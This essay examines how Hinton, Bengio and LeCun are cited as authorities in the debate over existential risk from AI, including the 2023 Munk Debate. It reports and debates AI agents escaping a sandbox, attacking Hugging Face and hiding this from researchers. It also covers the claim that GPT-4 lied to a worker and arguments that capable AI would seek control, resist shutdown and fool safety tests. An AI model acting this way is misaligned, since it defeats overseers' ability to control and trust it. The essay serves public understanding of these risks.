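# Hinton, Bengio and LeCun as authorities in the debate over AI risk

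## How did three winners of the same prize come to take opposite sides?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's artificial intelligence. The press has called them the "godfathers of AI" ever since. Since 2023, Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could end humanity or take control away from it. LeCun dismisses the idea, and had done so in print years before the other two began to warn about it.

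The dispute is about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. Few people can work through the arguments for themselves, so many rely on deference, moving their own belief towards an expert's because the expert holds it. Anyone who cites a laureate to persuade others makes an appeal to authority, which offers a person's standing as a reason to believe what the person says. Such an appeal can be sound, as when a patient takes a cardiologist's word about a heart valve, but it is harder to use when the authorities contradict each other. It would then help to know each authority's track record, meaning how their earlier checkable predictions turned out.

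### What the prize was for

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and passes on a signal of its own. Training means giving the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusting the connections to reduce the error. Nobody writes the rules by which the network recognises a cat or translates a sentence. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers of units.

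For decades most computer scientists expected little from neural networks. When Hinton began his graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had left the field with the impression that they were nonsense, according to *Neural Net Worth*, a Communications of the ACM article for which the magazine interviewed all three winners. A standard objection was that training would get stuck in local minima, settings of the connections where any small change increases the error even though far better settings exist elsewhere. LeCun told the magazine that experiments, not theorems, settled the matter by showing that bad minima were rare and that bigger networks worked better. Wide acceptance came in 2012, when Hinton and two students won ImageNet, a contest in identifying objects in photographs, by a large margin. By then the three winners had known each other for a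 long time. LeCun had been a postdoctoral fellow in Hinton's laboratory, and he and Bengio had worked together at Bell Labs in the early 1990s.

ACM (2019) announced the award on 27 March 2019, for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that had made deep neural networks an essential part of computing. Hinton helped to develop backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates the error at the network's output and works backwards through the layers to find how much to change each connection. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which apply the same feature detector at every position in an image, so the network has to learn what an edge looks like only once. Bengio came up with word embeddings, patterns of activity that stand for words. Large language models (LLMs), the deep-learning systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting text and still start by turning words into patterns of this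 kind.

ACM honoured Hinton, Bengio and LeCun for making neural networks work. The citation includes nothing about predicting the networks' effects on society or keeping them under control, and none of the three had made his name in either subject. They had, however, correctly predicted that neural networks would work at all when that view was unpopular.

### Where they stood in 2019

In the interviews for that article, the three sounded alike. LeCun called machines "very, very stupid" and said the best of them had less common sense than a house cat. Bengio thought that more general intelligence would require new concepts of how learning works, and that human-level AI might take "a very long time". They worried about what people would do with the technology. Hinton named autonomous weapons, and LeCun named government surveillance and companies that ignore bias in their algorithms. Bengio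 had helped write the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI published in December 2018.

Hinton, too, once believed that AI would not surpass human intelligence within our lifetimes, Goodyear writes in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*.

LeCun had already gone further than the other two by addressing the possibility of a machine takeover directly. In a 2019 article he co-wrote for *Scientific American*, he argued that people "dramatically overestimate the threat of an accidental A.I. takeover". Humans evolved as primates among whom intelligence helped to win social dominance, he argued, so they assume that anything intelligent will want to dominate. In his view, intelligence is an adaptation like claws or flight and does not by itself produce a drive for domination, "any more than horns do". Eleanor Pringle quoted this argument in *Fortune*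 four years later.

This difference looks important in hindsight, but it was easy to miss at the time because none of the three was alarmed. LeCun was calm for two separate reasons. He thought human-level AI was far off, and he thought it would have no wish to rule anyone when it came. Hinton and Bengio gave only the first reason in what they said in those years. If they were reassured mainly by the belief that human-level AI was far off, a sudden sign that it was closer would change their views a lot and LeCun's hardly at all.

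### The spring of 2023

The shock came from a new generation of LLMs, above all ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and GPT-4, which followed in March 2023. Bengio acted first, signing an open letter that March that asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Fortune lists him as its first signatory, ahead of Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Hinton did not sign, but he told CBS the same month that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less.

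On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google, where he had worked since the company bought his start-up in 2013. He said in the interview, as relayed in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), that he left so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He thought Google had acted responsibly, but that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". He said he consoled himself for his part in creating it with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

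In a September 2025 interview with the *Financial Times*, Hinton denied that he had resigned in order to speak out (summarised in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment*). He said he wanted to retire because he was 75 and could no longer program as well as before, and since he was leaving anyway, he "could talk about the risks". This partly agrees with his account in May 2023, when he gave his age as one reason for leaving. But the later account makes his resignation weaker evidence of how sure he was about the risks, because someone who was retiring anyway gives up less than someone who leaves a job in order to give a warning.

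Hinton told *MIT Technology Review*, "I have suddenly switched my views," in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted. He now thought that AI was close to human intelligence and would go far beyond it. He explained the switch at a conference two days after the *Times* article. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* gives the fullest report of that talk.

Hinton said he had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but two observations now counted against this. First, an LLM has far fewer connections than a human brain, yet by his estimate it holds a thousand times as much knowledge as a person does. This suggests that training stores more knowledge in each connection than the brain's way of learning does. Second, many copies of one model can run on different machines, and because their connections are identical, a change that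 one copy learns will work in all the others. "Whenever one learns anything, all the others know it," he said. People have to share knowledge by teaching, which is slow and loses much of it.

Hinton expected that someone would eventually give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, the intermediate aims that serve a larger task, and he noted that some versions of ChatGPT could already do so. Because having more control helps with almost any task, he argued, a capable system would tend to seek it whatever its makers had asked for. The system would not need a body, because if it had read Machiavelli and every novel ever written, it could manipulate people into acting for it.

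The observations about learning concern neural networks, which Hinton understands as well as anyone alive. His argument about control, however, concerns what a capable system would pursue, and in 2023 he supported it mainly by reasoning, with little experimental evidence. It also addresses the claim in LeCun's 2019 article that intelligence brings no drive to dominate. Hinton's argument doesn't require such a drive, because any sufficiently open-ended goal would have the same effect. He offered no remedy. He said that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect competing companies and countries to do it.

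Bengio spoke more personally in public that spring. "You could say I feel lost," he told the BBC at the end of May, adding that one had to keep going and encourage others to think. Headlines described this as regret over his life's work, which is stronger than his words as quoted in Fortune. He proposed that governments register the companies that build powerful models and audit what they do, and that people who work closely with these systems receive ethics training and hold some kind of certificate. In the same week, he and Hinton signed a short public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

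LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, had seen the same models but did not draw the same conclusion. He saw no point in slowing research, though he favoured regulating products that reach the public. Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that, at a press event in Paris in June, LeCun called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He called the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", repeating the argument of 2019. He added that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who found a design unsafe would not build it. He compared asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, since turbojets did not yet exist and engineers made them extremely reliable once they did.

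LeCun also granted that there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. All three therefore expect machines more intelligent than humans, which narrows the dispute to how soon they will arrive and what will follow. LeCun's turbojet comparison assumes that engineers will be able to learn from early failures and fix them, and the three disagree about whether engineers could do that with a system smarter than themselves.

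### From 2024 to the end of 2026

In October 2024, Hinton won a second major prize for work on neural networks, the Nobel Prize in Physics, which he shared with the physicist John Hopfield. It adds to his standing, but it does not make him a better-qualified forecaster. Fortune (2024) reported the prize alongside a remark he had made on television the year before: "I can't see a path that guarantees safety."

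He has since estimated, according to Ma, a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity after the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. On 9 September 2026 the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked him about a different estimate, from a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Hinton replied that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", then added, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) quotes these words, but its summary says he endorsed "over" 10%, which is more than he said. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父"辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, he also called it silly to put the chance at only 1%.

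The two estimates can't be read as a trend, because the older one is conditional on superintelligence and has no deadline, while the BBC's question set a ten-year deadline and no condition. His timeline has clearly shortened. 凤凰网 reports him as saying that he once placed the possible catastrophe 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. The percentage is better read as a refusal to call the risk negligible than as the result of a calculation, and his own second sentence supports that reading.

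Hinton's reasons have changed little since 2023, but he can now cite incidents. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton says the agents had orders to exploit a software flaw, worked out how to collaborate, and then hid what they had done from the researchers. He argues that such systems care mainly about achieving "whatever goal you give them", so they could adopt a subgoal that pushes people aside without any malice. That September he spoke at a closed briefing for US senators, and he wants independent evaluators under government authority to test models. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence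 warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that he saw "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. His regret, however, seems to have faded. He told TMTPost in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that without him things might have come a week or two later, "so I don't feel that guilty".

While Hinton has mostly given interviews, Bengio has built institutions. He became chair of the International AI Safety Report after the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the report, about a hundred experts summarise the evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Some thirty countries back the project, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal. Its main project, which he calls "Scientist AI", is a system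 that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. This design removes the source of the worry about subgoals, since a system with no goals has no use for control. Of the three, Bengio has changed the most in practice, because he has turned his own research towards safety, which had nothing to do with the 2018 award. His tone has not softened. On 24 November 2026, CBS News used the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

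LeCun's opinion stayed the same when he changed employers. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to found its AI research laboratory, and left at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs in Paris. The company builds world models, systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves and to predict what an action will do. This is in line with his complaint of many years that networks trained on text or labelled pictures lack any grasp of how the world works. That view helps explain why the success of LLMs impressed him less than it did Hinton and Bengio.

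LeCun's latest statement on AI risk comes from an interview with *Fortune* on 1 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His widely repeated phrase "zero concerns" referred to the recent incidents with rogue agents. Like Hinton, he had the Hugging Face attack in mind, but he interpreted it in the opposite way. He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and the whole affair was "totally preventable".

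The two accounts hardly conflict on the facts. Both men say that the agents were following instructions. Hinton considers that the problem, because pursuing an assigned goal was enough to produce deception and a break-out, while LeCun sees ordinary bad engineering that competent people can fix. LeCun still holds the conclusion he published in 2019, but part of his argument for it has changed. In 2023 he told an audience in Paris that experts could be trusted to keep AI safe. By 2026 he was saying that many of the laboratories building it lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

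## How are their names used as arguments?

Most people learn what Hinton, Bengio and LeCun think from a campaigner, a journalist or a senator rather than from their own writing. The speaker mentions a prize and an opinion in the same sentence and leaves the listener to infer that the prize lends weight to the opinion. These appeals to authority take four main forms, and each needs a premise that the speaker usually leaves out.

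### The inventor's warning

On 10 September 2026, Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* introduced Hinton as a Nobel winner "who quit Google so he could warn" about AI. The implied argument is that the man who built the technology is afraid of it and gave up his job to say so. This assumes that inventing something gives a person insight into what it will do to the world, and that people who speak against their own interest are probably sincere.

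The assumption that people are sincere when they speak against their own interest is a good rule of thumb, and courts use it too. But it only supports the speaker's sincerity, and a sincere person can be wrong. It is also weaker in Hinton's case than Common Dreams made it seem, because he had told the *Financial Times* a year earlier that he was retiring anyway.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, attacked the same assumption in the autumn of 2023. He told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks to bring in strict regulation and shut down competition. VentureBeat reported on the dispute, which Hinton and LeCun joined on social media. Ng's suspicion is plausible when applied to a company that sells AI, since costly rules tend to hurt small rivals most, but it does not fit a retired professor with no product to protect. LeCun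 did not go as far as Ng. He wrote that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" about existential risk, but that they were wrong.

### The head count

In May 2023, days after the news that Hinton had left Google, a writer who goes by jai pointed out in an essay that two of the three laureates were now worried, and later turned the essay into a video script. jai used the count only to show that nobody could still call the danger a fringe idea that real experts ignore, and two winners of the field's highest prize are enough to show that.

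Other writers treat the two-to-one split among the three men as evidence in itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, on a page titled *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, they ask readers to imagine that two thirds of the most decorated physicists had warned about a new kind of bomb while one third called the warning ridiculous. The comparison works only if three people are a fair sample of informed opinion and each made up his mind separately. ACM honoured the three for one line of research, not as a sample of expert opinion, and they had known each other for decades.

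Yudkowsky and Soares also report that Hinton puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%, although he usually says 10% to 20%. They call the higher number his "independent personal assessment", which presumably means his view before he adjusts for the opinions of less worried colleagues. Writers who cite Hinton as an authority can therefore use either figure.

### The builder's dismissal

LeCun has made his own appeal to authority. In spring 2023 he called people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers". He also called it a "simple fact", as quoted by jai, that those terrified of AGI "are rarely the people who actually build AI models". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can.) LeCun assumes that the people who build a system know best how dangerous it could become. Citing Hinton's warnings because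 he is an inventor of the technology depends on the same premise, so anyone who rejects it when LeCun uses it should be careful about using it for Hinton.

jai replied by listing builders who were worried, starting with LeCun's two co-laureates. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had told *Time* that January that many people in the field "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". OpenAI had written in February that it would operate as if the risks were existential. In March, Anthropic had placed the difficulty of developing advanced AI safely anywhere between very easy and impossible. There have been more such cases since. In September 2026 two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), growing numbers of US lawmakers called for new rules in response.

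But LeCun said "rarely", so a few famous exceptions don't refute him. A survey could, but the one in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives him some support. Field asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. Those who thought of future AI as an uncontrollable agent were also less likely to work in engineering.

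Yet people can think a risk is overstated without thinking it absurd. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the industry professionals leaned the same way. These averages are rough, because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

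LeCun soon changed his argument. In the exchange with Ng and Hinton, he accused technology leaders of a "superiority complex" because they seemed to think it acceptable for them to build AI but not for everybody else. He was criticizing builders who fear AI, though a few months earlier he had played down how many of them there were.

### Disagreement as evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares also use LeCun's dissent, as evidence that AI is an immature field, in a state like that of alchemy. They write that "roughly 100 of 100" scientists in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have said that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe, but the three laureates split two to one on the risk from AI. They admit that this disagreement does not establish their book's thesis, and claim only that it fits an immature field better than a mature one.

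The inference assumes that experts in a mature field agree about its dangers, but they agree about some dangers and not others. The "100 of 100" is a guess, and it concerns a type of weapon whose effects the world had already seen. A closer parallel comes from 1942, before any atomic bomb existed, when the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it almost certainly would not. Nobody knows how to do such a calculation for superintelligence, and in that respect the comparison favours Yudkowsky and Soares.

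Experts in mature fields agree much less about forecasts that depend on what people will do. Physicists who agreed on how a hydrogen bomb would work still disagreed about whether building one would make the world safer. Part of the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun is of this kind, since LeCun trusts engineers to find and fix the faults in AI systems in time and Hinton does not.

Field's survey suggests that some experts may also disagree because they haven't met the arguments. Hinton's argument about subgoals rests on an idea called "instrumental convergence", which 63% of respondents had never heard of or knew only by name. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas of this sort, though worry may instead lead people to read about them. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for LeCun's disagreement, because he has been arguing against the takeover scenario in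 print since 2019.

The inference from the laureates' disagreement to the field's immaturity is therefore plausible but weak. LeCun could accept it and still see no cause for alarm, because his turbojet comparison already assumes an immature field. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this reply and grant that immaturity is a sign of safety in most fields, since physicists still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built a bomb. They think AI is different because companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding how they work. Their case for alarm depends on that claim, and its truth does not depend on whether the three laureates agree.

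### In public and before legislators

The one-sentence extinction statement, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety in May 2023, calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It contains no argument, so readers had only the signatures to go on. The Center listed Hinton first and Bengio second, ahead of the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. LeCun did not sign. With two professors at the top, the list looked less like a message from the industry, a suspicion Ng voiced a few months later.

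Journalists often use a credential in place of Bengio's name, as in The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, which reported on an interview he gave to the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025. The article argues that his credentials make it hard to dismiss him as an uninformed alarmist. This is fair, since his citation count, which records how often other researchers refer to his papers, shows that he knows neural networks extremely well. But the count doesn't measure how accurate his forecasts have been, and the headline uses it to introduce a forecast.

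The Next Web adds that Bengio is hard to accuse of "performative caution", because he has redirected his career towards safety. But that move also changed his interests. His laboratory, LawZero, started with $30 million from donors who include the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, so it now depends on people who take the danger seriously. He began to warn two years before LawZero existed, so the money does not explain why he started.

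Legislators have heard from all three laureates. Bengio testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and LeCun to the Senate's intelligence committee that September. In October, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

In 2024 Hinton and Bengio endorsed California's SB 1047 in an open letter, while LeCun opposed it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, also opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Supporters and opponents could each cite a founder of deep learning, so a legislator who wanted to defer to one had to choose between them.

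Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a pause in AI development, invited senators to a private briefing on 16 September 2026 and promised them "some of the leading experts in the world". Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, names three speakers, none of them a sceptic: Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. In his invitation Sanders also cited a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he thought that neither it nor OpenAI, his former employer, took the dangers seriously. Coxon and Cotra had recent first-hand knowledge. Hinton, who had left Google three years earlier, did not, but he lent the briefing the prestige of a Nobel Prize.

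After the meeting, Hinton warned that there was "one year, perhaps" left to set limits, according to Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report. On the same day, Republican senator Rand Paul blocked a bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required a "kill switch" for AI, as Touchberry reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026). Kennedy had tried to fast-track the bill, so a single objection was enough to stop it, and its defeat doesn't show how many senators Hinton persuaded.

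Hinton himself told CNN that week that a kill switch would not work in the long run. The News International's headline, *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026), omits that he was talking about the long run. An opponent of the bill could quote that headline against it, although Hinton wants more regulation of AI.

### Do the names change minds?

Researchers have tested messages about AI risk on the public several times, but apparently never by randomly varying whether a message included the name of Hinton, Bengio or LeCun. The effect of their names on public opinion is therefore unknown, and the amount of press coverage they get doesn't measure it.

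Ordinary polls are weak evidence of whether the signatories' names persuade people. In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities put the extinction statement to 2,407 US adults and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It did not vary what respondents learned about the signatories. In April, Rethink Priorities had asked about the letter calling for a pause, telling people that "some" technology leaders had signed it and that others objected. It estimated support for a pause at 51%, while the polling company YouGov had found 58% to 61% with three other wordings, one of which mentioned more than a thousand signatories. Mentioning so many signatories may have raised support, but these were separate polls, and one of YouGov's wordings also included a statement of opposition and still produced 60%.

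The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of existential risks, has come closest to testing a laureate's warning. In April 2023 it questioned 350 US adults before and after they saw one of seven news items, with 50 people per item. One item was a Fox News article in which an AI "godfather", evidently Hinton, said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

The Fox article was among the weakest items. About 30% of its readers became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 52% for an article in *The Economist*. The Fox article raised its readers' average estimate of the risk by about 4 percentage points and their concern by 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 10. The estimate rose most, by 11 points, after an essay by Yudkowsky, who has no comparable prize. These results don't show that Hinton's name made the article less persuasive, because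 the items also differed in content, length and outlet. Only 55% of the Fox article's readers had any trust in Fox, compared with more than 80% for the outlets that did best. The study also describes no control group that read something unrelated.

The research group AI Impacts tested an argument that appealed to general expert opinion instead of a famous name. It polled about 570 people and showed each of them one of eleven arguments, including a dummy argument about AI and music production. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main poll of 500, 20% raised their estimate of the chance that AI would destroy or disempower humanity, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion did worst, below even the dummy.

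A commenter suggested that this was because the argument implied that experts put the risk at around 5%, while the median answer in the poll was 11%, so participants who deferred to the experts would have lowered their estimates. If that is right, some participants did defer to the experts. The commenter also wanted a version of the poll with named people, including Hinton and Bengio, and LeCun as a contrast. The original poll had fewer than 50 people per argument, which is too few to rank the arguments reliably.

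Other evidence suggests that warnings from well-known people convince some audiences and not others. For Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups of liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the three names with an account of the Hugging Face attack and saw what it calls a sizable persuasive effect. It reports no sample size or effect size, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the result is weak evidence at best. The result also may not apply to Hinton and Bengio, who don't sell AI as Musk, Altman and Amodei do.

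Existential risk may be a hard cause to promote, whoever presents it. In a test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that it was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomly varied both the message and its source in a representative US survey. This design could help answer the question about the laureates, but they applied it to racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, not to extinction.

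## What did Bengio and LeCun argue at the Munk Debate, and what did the vote show?

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and LeCun debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The event sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Bengio spoke in favour, alongside Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had helped lead the call for a pause that spring. LeCun spoke against, alongside Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Hinton did not take part in the debate.

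Each speaker had six minutes to open and a few more for a rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion, which left little room for detail. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four beforehand for the Canadian outlet The Hub, and Bengio and LeCun often explained their reasoning more fully in those interviews.

### Would a machine try to take control?

Griffiths asked Bengio why an AI system would want to harm anyone. Bengio gave the argument about subgoals that Hinton had made that May, but he began with survival. A system can't reach any goal if someone switches it off first. It can stay on more easily if it controls its surroundings, including the people who could switch it off. Pleasing or fooling those people may then be useful to it.

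Bengio thinks it is very hard for an AI's makers to choose its goal carefully enough. He told The Hub that the goal people write down will not quite match what they intend, and he cited economics and more than a decade of research on AI safety and on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward). Economists know the problem from workplaces. A company that pays its call centre by the number of calls, for example, gets short calls, whether or not the customers are satisfied.

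LeCun replied with the argument about dominance he had first published in 2019, adding some new examples. He said that baboons and chimpanzees live in hierarchies and compete for rank, while orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody, and that the cleverest humans are generally not the ones who want to lead. He argued that people could therefore build intelligent machines that are "subservient to us".

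LeCun's orangutan example is a good answer to the claim that intelligence by itself produces ambition. But Bengio's argument, like Hinton's, doesn't assume that machines would be ambitious. To answer Bengio, LeCun has to explain why controlling people would never help a machine achieve its goals, and his explanation relies on a particular design.

LeCun calls the design "objective-driven AI". According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, he told the audience that objectives and safety constraints would govern everything such a system did, and that engineers could hardwire emotions such as empathy into it. In the interview, he said he had a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." He also called today's LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within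 five years. Somebody would have to write the objectives for an objective-driven system, so Bengio's worry about the gap between written and intended goals applies there too.

Mitchell gave a different reason not to worry. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand what they meant, so if they asked it to fix climate change, it would know that they did not want to be wiped out in the process. But a machine could understand the request perfectly and still not care. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote an analysis of the debate, compares this to a high-functioning sociopath who knows that other people think murder is wrong but does not care.

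Mitchell had a stronger argument about the evidence. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. She looked into the story and found that a person had guided the model through every step, suggested hiring the worker, and typed everything in. In 2023 the subgoal argument still rested mostly on reasoning, so losing a vivid example of deception weakened it.

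### Turbojets and nuclear cars

LeCun most wanted the audience to remember that AI safety is "just another engineering problem". He repeated the turbojet comparison he had used in Paris earlier that month, partly to argue that people find it hard to imagine safe human-level AI because nobody has invented the architecture for it.

LeCun also said that engineers would reach human-level AI in stages, and that it would not simply "emerge" one day. They would first build systems considerably less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox where they could switch them off, and then gradually make them smarter. On stage he suggested starting at about the level of a mouse and checking that each version behaved properly before going further.

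Tegmark objected that the damage a technology can do grows with its power, and that refining a design after each failure works only while the failures are small enough to survive. LeCun's staged approach also depends on tests that an unsafe system can't pass. A jet engine with a cracked blade doesn't behave better because an inspector is watching, but if Bengio's subgoal argument is right, a capable AI system may find it useful to fool people. It could then pass the tests at every stage and still be unsafe.

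LeCun said that if engineers never find a safe design, "we're just not going to build it". He pointed out that in the 1950s people had seriously considered nuclear-powered cars, and that the American government had funded Project Orion, a nuclear-powered rocket, before everyone concluded that having nuclear energy everywhere was too dangerous. These are cases of restraint, but buyers could do without a nuclear car, and in the 1950s governments also built thousands of nuclear weapons because their rivals were building them.

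AI may be closer to the weapons in this respect. Tegmark argued that companies that keep human workers and managers will lose to companies that replace them with AI, and that armies and governments face the same pressure. People could then gradually hand over control without any machine seizing it. According to Video Highlight, Bengio brought up fossil fuel companies, whose pursuit of profit had diverged from what society needed. Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*, a commentary published after the debate, objected that LeCun was asking for the public's trust when other experts had been absolutely confident that their inventions were safe until people died.

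LeCun made an exception for people with bad intentions, the danger Bengio put first. When Griffiths asked Bengio for his main point for listeners, he said that once AI smarter than people is easy to obtain, it is "almost certain" that somebody will give it instructions that lead to a major catastrophe, through malice or misunderstanding. LeCun answered that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. He noted that social networks already rely on AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. But a missed post does limited harm, so that defense can fail often and still be useful. It is a poor guide to stopping an attack that has to succeed only once, such as the release of an engineered virus.

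Mitchell also told The Hub that misuse was the other side's only plausible scenario. She still did not think it could end civilisation, because an attack would have to get through the many layers of institutions and technology that protect society from sudden shocks.

### How soon?

Bengio said he did not know when superhuman AI would arrive. He thought GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself, because it answered by something like intuition and could not deliberate first. Many researchers were trying to add that ability, and they might succeed in a few years or a few decades. He told Griffiths he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, since the world had already spent decades doing "not much" about climate change. If preparing for AI takes that long, uncertainty about the date is a reason to start early.

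On when advanced AI might arrive, LeCun was closer to his opponents, Bengio and Tegmark, than to his partner, Mitchell. According to Steven Byrnes's summary in *Munk AI debate* (2023), LeCun thought human-level AI might come in 5 to 20 years, through research such as his own and not through LLMs. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might come in the same period. Mitchell thought that LLMs had fundamental limits, that LeCun's research programme would fail too, and that AI capable of threatening humanity would not arrive in the foreseeable future.

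The two sceptics, Mitchell and LeCun, both argued "no", but for different reasons, and accepting one case means rejecting part of the other. If Mitchell is right, nobody needs LeCun's safe design for a long time. If LeCun is right about the timing, her main reassurance fails and much depends on whether his design works. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, suspects that the disagreement helped them, because LeCun looked moderate next to Mitchell, who dismissed the risk flatly. He calls this speculation and acknowledges his bias towards Bengio's side.

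A table in von Wendt's essay also originally misreported Bengio's estimate of the existential risk from AI as 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in the comments that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI. It wasn't his own estimate, but came from a show of hands he had requested among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. Von Wendt corrected the table. Someone who gives superhuman AI a 30% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of ending in extinction if it does arrive, puts the overall risk at only 3%.

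LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million.

### What the dispute turns on

Byrnes is not a neutral judge. He sides with the motion and thinks AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years. But he agreed with Mitchell that LLMs were a dead end, and he was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs. He criticizes both teams, and Bengio in particular for nearly conceding on stage that AI is worth worrying about only if it comes within 20 years. Bengio had said nearly the opposite in the interview.

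Byrnes argues that part of the disagreement was about what "poses a threat" means. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, because fire departments and building codes stop them. An onlooker can reasonably say that such fires are not much of a problem, but the fire chief has to treat them as a serious danger every day. LeCun took the onlooker's view, saying there was no existential risk because engineers would deal with it. Bengio and Tegmark took the chief's, saying people must admit the risk so that engineers will deal with it. Two voters who agreed on how likely a disaster was could therefore vote differently.

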